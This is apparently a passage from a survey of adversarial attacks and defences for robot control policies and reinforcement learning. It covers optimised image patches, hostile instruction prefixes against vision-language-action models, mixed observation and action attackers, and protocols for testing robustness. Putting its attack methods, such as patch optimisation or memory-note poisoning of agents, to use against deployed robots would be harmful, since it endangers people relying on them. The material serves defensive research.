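The gains are mostly small. Each figure in the last column covers 2,000 runs, so chance could explain the half-point lead over RIPT-VLA. The adaptive noise schedule gives a clearer gain of 3.9 points. Most of the advantage over imitation in that column comes from reinforcement learning itself. Nearly all of it comes from the Long tasks, where RIPT-VLA scored 72.2 and OpenVLA-OFT scored 40.8.

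Action noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 did the most damage, leaving the November method at 22.7 per cent. Shifting the image came next, at 42.1 per cent. A penalty on tiny input changes offers little protection when the image moves by many pixels. We can't use these results to rank the two RobustVLA methods, because the tests differ too much. In the October tests, π0 scored 63.5 per cent under uniform action noise of at most 0.04, but in the November tests it scored 77.5 per cent under much larger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

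### When a policy ignores its instructions

In both sets of tests, the trainers chose the corruptions they trained against. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested ten existing models on seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks, none of which was optimised to cause failure.

| What changed | Average loss over ten models (points) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
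| Nothing | – | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 62.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Sensor noise | 39.8 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 29.7 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Background | 23.1 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

RIPT-VLA scored within three points of OpenVLA-OFT on every change, so reinforcement learning without a robustness measure gave no general protection.

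Rewording the instructions reduced performance less than any other change except a new background. To find out why, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on the Object tasks and fell sharply only on the Long tasks. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to reach for the original object. The models had apparently learned to match movements to scenes and made little use of the words.

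A policy that ignores an input can't be misled or corrected by it. The always-stay policy in the earlier three-state example was immune to false observations because it ignored what it observed. A robust policy should act the same when an instruction's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and differently when the meaning changes. Rewording tests don't measure whether a policy responds to changes in meaning.

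More varied data helped with some of these weaknesses. After fine-tuning on over 20,000 varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under new camera viewpoints, but it still scored only 30.3 per cent from new starting poses.

### PerturBot: training against shortcuts

In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trace this behaviour to the demonstrations. The object nearest the wrist camera is nearly always the right one, because the demonstrator is reaching for it. If every demonstration with a bowl involves picking it up, the word "bowl" is enough to predict a grasp. And since every successful grasp leads to a lift, the robot may lift even when its gripper has closed on nothing. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't remove these shortcuts.

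Their method, PerturBot, is imitation learning with three changes to the data:

1. Insert a distracting object into the wrist-camera image, away from the path of the grasp. The recorded action remains correct, but "reach for the nearest thing" no longer predicts it.
2. Add detailed captions that state which hand moves, what it does and which object it handles, so that the words carry more of the information needed to act.
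3. Add segments of random motion and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did. A failed grasp might supply "move the empty gripper left and open it".

Liu and colleagues also propose a score that gives no credit for ignoring an input. Let $R$ be how much the action changes when it shouldn't, relative to its normal size, and let $S$ be the share of the required change that the policy makes when it should. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is

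$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores its instruction has $R=0$ and $S=0$, so it scores zero. With $R=0.2$ and $S=0.6$, the score is 0.69.

The table gives results on a real robot, in per cent. The first column covers 50 pick-and-place cases, and the other two come from separate sets of 50 trials each.

| Training | Tasks completed | Reached for a distractor | Lifted an empty gripper |
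|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| Twice the demonstrations | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| No wrist camera | 26 | 12 | 88 |
| PerturBot | 84 | 20 | 24 |

The policy without a wrist camera was the least affected by distractions but performed the task worst. When asked for a particular object, it chose correctly in 48 per cent of trials, compared with 90 per cent for PerturBot. PerturBot's language score rose from 0.24 to 0.57, a large gain, but the policy still leaves much of the instruction unused.

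The distractors in these trials resembled those in the training data, and nobody optimised them to fool the policy. PerturBot therefore reduces a cause of fragility, but its resistance to a deliberate attacker is unknown. It also can't teach recoveries that no recording contains, because a correct label for a failed grasp doesn't show the robot how to try again.

### STRONG-VLA: corrupted data first, clean data second

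PerturBot mixes its altered data into ordinary training. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that such mixing creates conflicting aims, because attending to detail helps on clean inputs but hurts on corrupted ones. They train by imitation in two stages. The first introduces corrupted instructions and then corrupted images, each progressing from mild to severe. The second uses only clean demonstrations.

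Their 28 types of interference, including the hostile instructions, are sampled or written in advance. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in per cent for types that were in the training data and types that weren't.

| Training | Text, familiar | Text, new | Images, familiar | Images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Clean and corrupted data mixed | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
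| First stage only | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
| Both stages | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

Separating the stages helps a little with text and hardly at all with familiar image corruptions. Neither approach improved resistance to new image corruptions.

The text results also show that a model can ignore an instruction's meaning and still be vulnerable to hostile text. A hostile prefix cut plain OpenVLA-OFT's score from 96.5 to 1.5 per cent, although Fei and colleagues found that the model coped with reworded instructions and sometimes with no instruction. After both stages of training, it scored 86.3 per cent with the prefix.

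Comparisons with the October RobustVLA are less convincing. On OpenVLA, Xie and colleagues report that their method scored 69.3 per cent under colour changes, compared with 38.1 per cent for the October method. Under Gaussian image noise, their method scored 1.0 per cent and the October method 60.9 per cent. The October figures are identical to those Guo and colleagues published. In Xie and colleagues' main test, OpenVLA without any defence scored 66.5 per cent under colour changes, so the two methods may have faced different strengths of corruption.

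The trials on a real arm had ten attempts per setting. With a hostile prefix, the trained policy moved a carrot into a bowl ten times, up from zero, but placed a cube on a plate only twice, up from once. Under clean conditions, its successes with the cube fell from eight to six.

### Optimised patches and the image encoder

A printed patch is a realistic attack because an attacker can stick it on a table without touching the robot's software. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents EDPA, an attack that optimises a patch covering about 5 per cent of the image. The patch pushes the image embeddings away from their normal values and disrupts their match with the instruction. To create it, an attacker needs only the encoders' weights.

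Their defence retrains the image encoder $E$ and leaves the rest of the policy alone. With $E_0$ the original encoder, $v$ a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with a patch, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

The encoder should therefore produce the original clean embeddings with or without the patch. The attacker updates the patch throughout training and restarts it from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist only one design. The method needs no recorded actions.

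UPA and UADA are older attacks that target OpenVLA's actions directly. The figures are OpenVLA's success rates in per cent, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Patch | Kind of interference | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Random pixels | Random | 53.3 | 72.9 |
| EDPA | Optimised | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| UPA | Optimised | 2.6 | 38.6 |
| UADA | Optimised | 2.6 | 21.7 |

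Even with the defence, the robot fails about two thirds of the time under EDPA, and 91 per cent of the time on the Long tasks. Results from random patches alone would suggest that the defence had solved the problem. The protection does carry over to UPA and UADA, which weren't part of the training.

The optimised patches often look like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in every training image from the main camera. Such overfitting would be another shortcut of the kind PerturBot targets.

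### Reusing a defence on other tasks

Retraining the encoder for every new task is expensive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, a study from November 2026, copy the protection from one task to another:

1. Retrain the encoder against EDPA on two source tasks. For each, subtract the old weights from the new ones to get an update $\Delta_i$.
2. Average the two updates to get $\bar\Delta$.
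3. Rescale the average to the mean length of the originals, $\Delta=\dfrac{r}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}\,\bar\Delta$, where $r$ is that mean length.
4. Add $\Delta$ to the encoder of the policy that needs protection. This policy needs no adversarial training of its own.

Step 3 matters because the updates point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. Two updates of length 1 at right angles would have an average of length 0.71. The real updates were almost at right angles, and their average had a length of 7.8, compared with 10.6 for the originals.

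In the main test, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT updates from the Spatial and Object tasks and attacked it with optimised patches on both cameras. Each pair of figures below gives success rates in per cent, first with patches optimised against the unprotected policy, then with patches optimised again against the protected one.

| Defence | Goal: original / re-optimised patches | Long: original / re-optimised patches |
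|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 / 22.2 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| Update from Spatial only | 87.2 / 72.6 | 68.6 / 34.6 |
| Plain average | 76.6 / 61.4 | 62.0 / 28.6 |
| Rescaled average | 95.4 / 81.2 | 79.4 / 46.6 |
| Encoder retrained on the same tasks | 96.2 / 85.4 | 85.2 / 43.8 |

The borrowed defence works nearly as well as retraining, but both are much weaker against re-optimised patches, especially on the Long tasks. The borrowed defence also has the same limits as the defence it came from. On plain OpenVLA's Goal tasks, success was 59.2 per cent under EDPA but 2.0 per cent under AGSD, another optimised patch attack. Success under AGSD rose to 71.8 per cent when the borrowed updates came from SARF, a newer defence.

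The study also tested printed EDPA patches on a real arm controlled by π0, with 100 trials for each of four tasks. The patches reduced average success from 68.0 to 20.3 per cent. The borrowed defence raised it to 45.8 per cent, close to the 48.5 per cent from retraining on the same task.

This is a rare test of a defence on a physical robot against an optimised attack, but the printed patches appear to have been designed for the unprotected policy. The simulated results suggest that patches optimised against the protected policy would do more damage. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* also doesn't report how often the protected policies succeed on the arm without an attack. In simulation, the same defence reduced π0's success rate without an attack from 81.0 to 75.8 per cent on the Long tasks.

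## Covering several attack surfaces in one training run

In the first section's cart example, braking at a reading of 8.3 metres protected the cart against either a short reading or a weak brake, but not both together. Most of the methods described since then protect only one attack surface. The October RobustVLA trains on altered actions and observations together, but its gains were much larger for observations. Someone training a policy needs to know how much protection carries over from one surface to another, and how to train for several at once.

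### Little protection carries over

Erdem and Üre (2025), in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained some policies against an attacker that changed only actions and others against one that changed only observations, using five attack strengths for each. With a few exceptions, returns fell when the policies faced the other kind of attack.

The same seems to be true of teams. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether policies that withstood one of 13 kinds of disturbance also tended to withstand the others. The link was significantly weaker across surfaces (observations, actions and environment) than between disturbances of the same surface. Policies trained with the EIR-MAPPO algorithm to resist altered actions were still vulnerable to false observations.

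This is to be expected, because training against altered actions doesn't teach a policy to discount false observations, and training against false observations gives it no practice with actions that aren't carried out as chosen.

### ASA-PPO

ASA-PPO, the method that Erdem and Üre propose, trains a single attacker to change both. At each step, the attacker sees the true state $s_t$ and outputs two sets of numbers between −1 and 1, $\bar a^{s}_t$ for the observation and $\bar a^{a}_t$ for the action. The policy receives the false observation $\tilde s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment executes $\tilde a_t$:

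$$\tilde s_t=s_t\,(1+\kappa\,\bar a^{s}_t),\qquad \tilde a_t=a_t+\eta\,\bar a^{a}_t$$

The strengths $\kappa$ and $\eta$ are fixed before training, and clipping keeps the changes within the limits $\lVert\tilde s_t-s_t\rVert\le\epsilon_s$ and $\lVert\tilde a_t-a_t\rVert\le\epsilon_a$. PPO trains the policy and the attacker alternately, switching after each batch of experience.

Erdem and Üre describe the attacker as distributing its budget across observations and actions, but in these formulas each surface has its own limit. Attacking the observations less therefore doesn't allow a stronger attack on the actions. The observation attack is also proportional to the reading. With $\kappa=0.05$, the attacker could shift the cart's position reading by 0.425 metres at 8.5 metres but by only 0.05 metres at 1 metre, and it couldn't change a reading of zero.

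The simplest mixed attacker is a single network that outputs the observation and action perturbations together. According to Erdem and Üre, this attacker concentrates on observations, so the policy trains mostly against observation attacks. ASA-PPO gives the attacker's network an observation branch and an action branch, and feeds the observation branch's output into the action branch. The action branch can then account for how the false observation will influence the action it is about to alter. The training objective averages the two branches' log-probabilities so that both count equally in each update. In *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations*, a doctoral thesis on the same method, Erdem (2025) also mentions a term that penalises large perturbations, but none of the thesis's formulas contains one.

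The three test tasks are swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it, spinning a hinge with a robotic finger, and running with a simulated cheetah. Both strengths were 0.05 for the pendulum and finger and 0.10 for the cheetah. Each cell gives the clean return, then the return under the ASA-PPO attacker, both out of 1,000.

| Training | Pendulum | Finger | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 933 / – | 931 / – | 919 / – |
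| Random noise on both surfaces | 760 / 193 | 873 / 15 | 827 / 518 |
| Attacks on actions only | 930 / 793 | 917 / 17 | 921 / 880 |
| Attacks on observations only | 929 / 441 | 975 / 12 | 909 / 720 |
| ASA-PPO | 932 / 922 | 886 / 798 | 908 / 915 |

On the finger task, training against one kind of attack gave almost no protection against the mixture. On the cheetah task, however, the policy trained only on altered actions lost just 41 points. Erdem and Üre suggest that the cheetah's many joints let it compensate for errors, whereas the other two tasks need precise timing. ASA-PPO's clean return was 45 points below ordinary PPO's on the finger task and close to PPO's on the other two.

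Some of these averages include runs that failed completely. On the pendulum, the noise-trained policy averaged 193 over 20 runs with a standard deviation of 386, which is what four near-perfect runs and sixteen runs with no reward would give.

The comparison also favours ASA-PPO because it is the only policy in the table that had trained against this kind of attacker. A policy trained against the naive mixed attacker did about as well against its own attacker, with returns of 920, 877 and 906. Erdem and Üre don't report how either policy did against the other's attacker or a fresh one. They tested both against attackers that changed only observations or only actions, and ASA-PPO had the higher return in all six comparisons. The gap was large only for the pendulum under false observations, where ASA-PPO scored 932 and the naive version 679. In the other five comparisons, it was between 0 and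 59 points.

Another problem, which Erdem points out, is that a mixed attacker uses a larger total budget than an attacker on one surface, so some of the extra damage may come from more interference and not from the combination. *SAJA* (2025), an attack on teams of policies, makes a fairer comparison by fixing the sum of the two limits at five levels from 0.02 to 0.10 and trying 11 ways of dividing each total. This still assumes that a change of 0.01 to a sensor is comparable to a change of 0.01 to a motor, and Erdem and Üre leave a common measure to future work.

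An attacker can also learn to divide a shared budget among several targets. *STA* (2026) trains an attacker to lead a driving policy into collisions. The policy uses several types of sensor input, and at each step the attacker decides whether to use some of its remaining budget and which input to disturb. It attacks only observations and is meant for testing policies, but the same design could also target motor commands.

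### GRAD and attacks that persist over time

GRAD is an earlier method from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. It comes from much the same group as WocaR, the worst-case method for false observations. Their starting point was that a standard attacker may push a robot hard one way at one step and hard the other way at the next, whereas real disturbances such as wind tend to persist. They therefore limit both the size of each change $p_t$ and how much it can differ from the one before:

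$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so the attacker needs ten steps to move from one extreme to the other. The $\bar\epsilon$ limit has no effect if it is at least $2\epsilon$.

In principle, the second limit can only weaken the best possible attack, because it removes options. Yet the attackers that Liang and colleagues trained against WocaR did more damage with a tight limit than with a loose one. The researchers explain that a smaller range of choices is easier to search, and that a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against. If so, the unrestricted attackers in earlier tests fell well short of the strongest attack their budget allowed.

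GRAD trains a population of policies and attackers with Policy-Space Response Oracles, raising both limits from zero during the first half of training. For mixed attacks, it extends PA-AD, the attacker with a "director" and an "actor". The director still chooses one change in the policy's behaviour, but one actor now finds a false observation to cause that change and a second actor alters the action directly. Adding the second surface therefore doesn't make the director's task any larger.

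Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in tasks of fixed length with a finite number of actions. The proof requires that only finitely many deterministic policies can be added to the population, so it doesn't cover their experiments, which used five simulated robots with continuous actions.

Each method was trained ten times, the policy with the median robustness was kept, and new attackers were trained from scratch against it. The table shows how much higher GRAD's return was than that of the other methods.

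| Surface attacked | Standard attacker | Time-correlated attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | – | 45 per cent on average |
| Actions | 17 per cent on the humanoid | 40 per cent on the humanoid |
| Both | Over 20 per cent on the humanoid | At least 10 per cent, and 30 per cent on several robots |

These are large leads against properly trained attackers, but GRAD also had more training. It ran for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and the humanoid, while the ATLA-type methods ran for 2 million or 10 million, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the population from that of the extra training. GRAD is also slow to train, taking about 20 hours on one graphics processor for the simpler robots and 40 for the others.

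Liang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each kind of attack, so their results provide little evidence on whether robustness carries over between observations and actions. They did test whether it carries over to other forms of interference. The policy trained on altered actions also did better than the two models of Tessler and colleagues when random actions replaced up to 20 per cent of its own, although it had never been trained with random replacements. In another test, the attacker had to keep each change close to the average of its last ten. Under this attack, GRAD scored 2,736 on the humanoid, compared with 2,017 for WocaR and 1,573 for PA-ATLA.

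Policy-Space Response Oracles does not require all the attackers in a population to use the same attack surface. One population could include attackers on observations, actions and physics, and the payoff table would show which of them still beat the policy. This would be a natural next experiment, though each extra kind of attacker would lengthen an already long training run.

### Changes in physics and lighting

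A policy encounters natural changes, such as a worn joint or a brighter room, far more often than it encounters an attacker. Erdem and Üre varied the mass of the pendulum and cheetah and the damping in the finger task from a quarter to twice the normal value. Policies trained on mixed attacks coped with mild changes, but at the extremes their returns fell more sharply than those of policies trained on a single surface. Erdem and Üre suspect that the larger combined budget made the policies specialise in resisting attacks. Covering two surfaces may therefore have reduced protection on the third, the environment.

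GRAD's results are more encouraging. Liang and colleagues compared it with two versions of RNAC, a method designed for uncertain physics. With a stiffer leg joint, Hopper's return was 2,692 under GRAD and 2,359 under the better version of RNAC. With a stiffer foot joint, Walker's returns were too close to show which method was better. When they restricted the motor in HalfCheetah's back, GRAD led by 1,369 to 1,143, but its return with a normal motor was 6,047. GRAD was therefore not robust to this change even though it outperformed RNAC, because it lost more than three quarters of its return.

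For images, the most worrying evidence is still Ezgi Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, which tested RADIAL and the state-adversarial penalty on Atari games. In one experiment, brightening the image by adding the same amount, between 3.1 and 20, to every pixel almost completely destroyed the performance of an adversarially trained policy but barely affected an ordinary one.

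Korkmaz's comparisons at fixed strengths are less clear. They reuse strengths that had already ruined ordinary policies, so the adversarially trained ones had little room to do worse. They also include an exception, a blur in BankHeist that cut the ordinary policy's score by 98 per cent but barely lowered that of the policy trained with the state-adversarial penalty.

Korkmaz argues that optimised attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while a brightness change affects the whole image, so training against one gives no protection against the other. The blur result fits this explanation, since blurring changes fine detail. But compression artefacts also change fine detail, and they ruined all three kinds of policy, so the explanation is incomplete.

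### Why attacking is easier than defending

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why new attacks keep defeating new defences. Its attacker may use any combination of surfaces, including the reward. The paper splits each time step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the policy receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the policy receives a reward. At each moment, the attacker sees the upcoming state, observation, action or reward and may replace it with another from a permitted set.

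If the attacker tracks what has happened within the step, it faces an ordinary Markov decision process. It moves four times per step, so its discount factor is $\gamma^{1/4}$, which discounts each full step by $\gamma$. If the sets of states, observations, actions and rewards are finite, the size of this process grows only polynomially with the size of the original task. The attacker can therefore compute or learn its best attack efficiently on any combination of surfaces. GRAD's time-correlated attacker fits the same model if its state also records the last change it made.

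This is consistent with Grand-Clément's result that finding the worst environment for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, because that result concerns an attacker whose choice in one state limits its choices in others. Here, the attacker's permitted choices depend only on the current step.

The defender must commit to a policy before the attacker picks the best response. McMahan and colleagues model this as a turn-based game in which the policy sees only the observation the attacker lets through. Even against a fixed attack strategy, finding a nearly optimal policy means solving a partially observable decision process, which is NP-hard. The best defence also needs memory in general. GRAD's policies have some, but ASA-PPO's do not.

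The problem becomes much easier if the policy can see the full state and the attacker can't falsify it:

| What the attacker may change | Attacker's goal | Length of task | Finding the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, including observations | Any | Any | NP-hard in general, even approximately |
| States, actions and rewards | To minimise the policy's return | Unlimited | Efficient to compute or learn |
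| States, actions and rewards | Any | Fixed number of steps | Efficient to compute |

The last two rows also require a finite set of possible rewards, unless the attacker leaves rewards unchanged. These cases are easier because the attacker sees the policy's chosen action before replying, so the policy gains nothing by being unpredictable. In a task of fixed length, the defender can start at the last step, work out the attacker's reply to each action, choose the action with the best outcome, then move back one step and repeat.

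McMahan and colleagues illustrate this on a 10-by-10 grid with lava, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal and stay there. The attacker can act only in two corner areas. The best ordinary policy earned 3 without an attack. The best attack on its observations reduced this to −100 and the best attack on its actions to −160, while moving the agent reduced it only to 0, because the agent could walk out of the lava. The computed defence took a path that was just as short but ran between the two corner areas, so it still earned 3 under the strongest attack.

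These algorithms need to list every state, which is impossible for most robots, but the result is still relevant when choosing which surfaces to cover. The defence problem is hard because of false observations, so adding them to a run that covers only actions and physics is a bigger step than adding physics to a run that covers only actions.

### Messages, memory and delays

Neither ASA-PPO nor GRAD trains against an attacker who can tamper with messages between agents, a policy's stored memory or the timing of its signals. The usual classification of attacks also has no separate category for these channels.

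A message is an action for its sender and an observation for its receiver. A hijacked teammate can send anything, so the natural budget is the number of teammates the attacker controls rather than the size of the change. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (2023), by Sun and colleagues, offers a defence for this case, and Liang and colleagues cite it among methods with theoretical guarantees.

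Memory can be a recurrent network's summary of the past or the notes a language-model agent saves for later. A false reading lasts one step unless the policy remembers it, but a single change to the memory can affect every later decision. McMahan and colleagues allow the policy to use its history but don't let the attacker edit it. Ordinary training runs may also be too short for attacks on saved notes. An attacker rewarded only for damage within the same run never learns to plant a false note for the agent to read in the next one, so the training run would have to include both the writing and the later reading.

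A delay can do harm without changing any signal. If the cart's position reading arrives 0.3 seconds late, the cart has already rolled another 0.6 metres, so the reading is wrong by that distance. A brake command that arrives 0.3 seconds late has the same effect. In either case, the cart that brakes at a reading of 8.5 metres would start braking at 9.1 metres and go over the edge. The natural budget for this attack is time, because the same delay causes twice the error at twice the speed. To train against delays, a simulator can hold recent readings and commands in a queue and let the attacker choose when to release them. The policy would also need to remember its recent commands, since it can't otherwise tell which have taken effect.

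## Testing whether a trained policy is robust

Suppose a walking robot's policy has a clean return of 3,000 and earns 2,800 (93 per cent) under the attacker it trained with. A tester then freezes the policy and trains a new attacker against it with the same budget, and the return drops to 900 (30 per cent). The lower figure is the better guide to deployment, because a real attacker can also adapt to the finished policy.

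The gap can be even wider in practice. In 2021 tests, Zhang and colleagues attacked a Hopper policy trained on false observations calculated from the critic's gradient. The table compares that policy with ordinary PPO under attacks that all have the same budget.

| Attack on the observations | Ordinary PPO | Trained on the critic attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 2,755 |
| Critic's gradient | 1,464 | 2,681 |
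| Random noise | 2,101 | 2,265 |
| Largest immediate change of action | 1,410 | 1,395 |
| The same, calculated on an imitation of the policy | 2,234 | 1,349 |
| Gradient of a specially trained value function | 794 | 1,219 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 636 | 291 |

The trained policy kept 97 per cent of its return under the attack it had trained against, but 11 per cent under the learned attacker. Training nearly doubled the return in one row, but made little difference in most of the others and lowered the return in two.

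### A test in six steps

1. Freeze the policy, together with any filter or memory that will run alongside it.
2. Measure its clean return.
3. Train fresh attackers of several kinds against it, and keep the lowest return.
4. Repeat with budgets from zero to well past the one used in training.
5. Test attack surfaces that played no part in training.
6. Do all this for policies from several training seeds, and report the median and the worst.

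Freezing the policy includes choosing the checkpoint before running the attacks, since a tester who chooses it after seeing the results will overstate the policy's robustness. Robustness can change quickly late in training. Under the value-function attack, one ATLA policy on Hopper earned a reward of 3,181 four fifths of the way through training and 2,244 at the end.

Most of the work in testing a policy is training new attackers against it. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each policy, with different learning rates and exploration settings, and reported the lowest return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that even this many may be too few. The settings that produce the strongest attackers against one training method are often ineffective against another, so a tester who reuses them can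 conclude that a policy is robust when the attacker was badly tuned. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers per policy and published advrl, a library of the standard attacks and defences.

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning are usually the strongest, but on 5 of the 28 policies that Zhang and colleagues tested, the value-function attack did more damage than the best learned attacker. An attacker's starting point also matters, as the attackers trained outside KataGo's own rounds showed.

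Keeping only the lowest of many results can overstate how strong the best attacker is, because some attackers look strong by luck. Suppose 150 attackers are equally good, the return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 500, and the tester averages 50 runs per attacker. The lowest average will then be about 190 points below the true average. Running the attacker with the lowest average again on new episodes removes this error.

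A larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does, so the return under the strongest attack cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured return rises, the attacker has failed to find the strongest attack. The test should keep raising the budget until the policy breaks. If it never does, either the policy doesn't need its observations or the attack isn't working. The test should also include small budgets, because *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* found that policies trained at one fixed strength could do poorly against much weaker attacks.

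Testers often average a policy's return over all the attack budgets in the sweep, which hides how the return changes as the budget grows. A policy that keeps its full return up to half the largest budget and then loses everything averages half its unattacked return. So does a policy that loses half its return under the slightest attack and no more under larger ones. The first policy is better if real attacks are small.

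A tester can check attack surfaces that the training did not cover by varying masses and frictions over a grid, as RRLS does, delaying the motor commands, or brightening the camera image. These tests can reveal where adversarial training has made the policy worse, as well as where it has failed to protect it. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that adversarial training with certified bounds limits how well policies generalise.

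The same training method can produce a robust policy with one random seed and a fragile one with another. If one training run in five goes wrong, testing three seeds will miss the problem 51 per cent of the time, and testing ten will miss it 11 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies per method, ranked them under the simpler attacks and used the learned attackers only on the median one. This avoided training thousands of attackers, but it leaves the worst policy unreported, and the learned attackers might have ranked the 21 differently.

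### Why the attacker fails

A policy can falsely look robust because it has adapted to one attacker, which Sun and colleagues name as a risk of ATLA's alternating training, or because the attacker plans only one step ahead. The most misleading cause is gradient masking, where the attacker can't get a useful direction from the gradient.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives a clear example of an attack failing because the gradient was zero, in image classifiers for paper ballots. The networks were so confident that they gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic then turned the gradient into zero. The attack worked again with a modified loss function, which showed that the networks had not been secure.

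The same thing can happen to a policy. If a network scores two actions 110 points apart, the worse action's probability is about $e^{-110}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The usual loss then has a gradient of zero. FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the attack leaves the observation unchanged and the tester records a perfect score.

Some results should make a tester suspicious:

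- A larger budget does less damage than a smaller one.
- PGD does less damage than FGSM, as happened with Ahmed's robot teams.
- Random noise does as much damage as a gradient attack.
- An attack calculated on a copy of the policy works better than the same attack on the original.

None of these proves that the gradient is the problem, since changing an action doesn't always lower the return, but each is a good reason to try another attacker. A random starting point or a different loss may be enough. Query-based search and reinforcement learning don't use the policy's gradient.

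Schott and colleagues give the example of defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first one's output probabilities. This makes small changes to the input less likely to change the decision, but effective gradient attacks and gradient-free attacks still succeed against the resulting models. Adaptive attackers have also broken defences for language models that had passed tests against fixed attacks.

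### RoAd-RL: filters that do more harm than the attack

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a library for testing policies against false observations. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC on Lunar Lander and a simulated motorway, then tested 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence, including some with no attack or no defence.

The defences are filters that alter each observation before the policy sees it. The results show that a defence can easily backfire, but they don't measure how well adversarial training protects a policy, because Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work.

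Each score below is the average return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the clean return without a filter, so a score of 1 means no average loss of return.

| Policy and attack | No filter | Average of last 3 readings | Rounding to 4 bits | Clipping outliers | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
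| Motorway, SAC, FGSM | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The detector replaces any suspicious reading with the last one it accepted. On the lander, this did far more damage than the attacks, probably because false alarms left the policy acting on old readings. Averaging helped the lander but nearly halved the SAC policy's score on the motorway, where the attack had done no harm. Mohan and colleagues are therefore too generous when they say that this filter "consistently achieves strong performance".

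Two of PPO's high scores under attack probably don't show robustness. On the lander task, it scored up to 1.47 under attack without a filter, meaning that it did better than when it wasn't attacked. The policy was poor to begin with, with a training score of 122.5 compared with 273.4 for DQN, and the disturbance sometimes helped. On the motorway task, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every filter, most likely because its choice of action hardly depended on what it observed.

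PGD also did less damage than FGSM to the DQN lander, which scored 0.85 under PGD and 0.79 under FGSM. The settings may explain this, because PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the true reading, it reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes the same way, while FGSM goes straight there. The attacks also did not account for the filters, so an attacker who knew about the averaging might undo its benefit.

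### ARB4WM: where and when to attack

A world model is a network that learns to predict how an agent's surroundings will change. An agent built on one keeps an internal summary of the situation and practises on imagined runs, so a false image can damage later decisions as well as the current one. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents, all variants of a design called Dreamer, on 20 simulated control tasks. The attackers had access to the agents' weights and altered the camera images.

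The benchmark compares five aims for the attacker: changing the agent's action, making the action more random, lowering the agent's estimate of its future return, pushing the agent's internal summary away from its normal value, and making that summary disagree with the world model's prediction. Across 80 pairs of agent and task, lowering the estimated return did the most damage in 32, making the action more random in 28, and changing the action, the usual aim in such tests, in only 12.

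The two aims that concern the internal summary came first in 4 pairs each, but part of this result may be an artefact. The published procedure starts its search from the true image. When the aim is to move the action or the summary away from its normal value, the gradient there is zero unless randomness or an earlier attack has already moved that value. Each PGD step is also a tenth of the budget, as in RoAd-RL.

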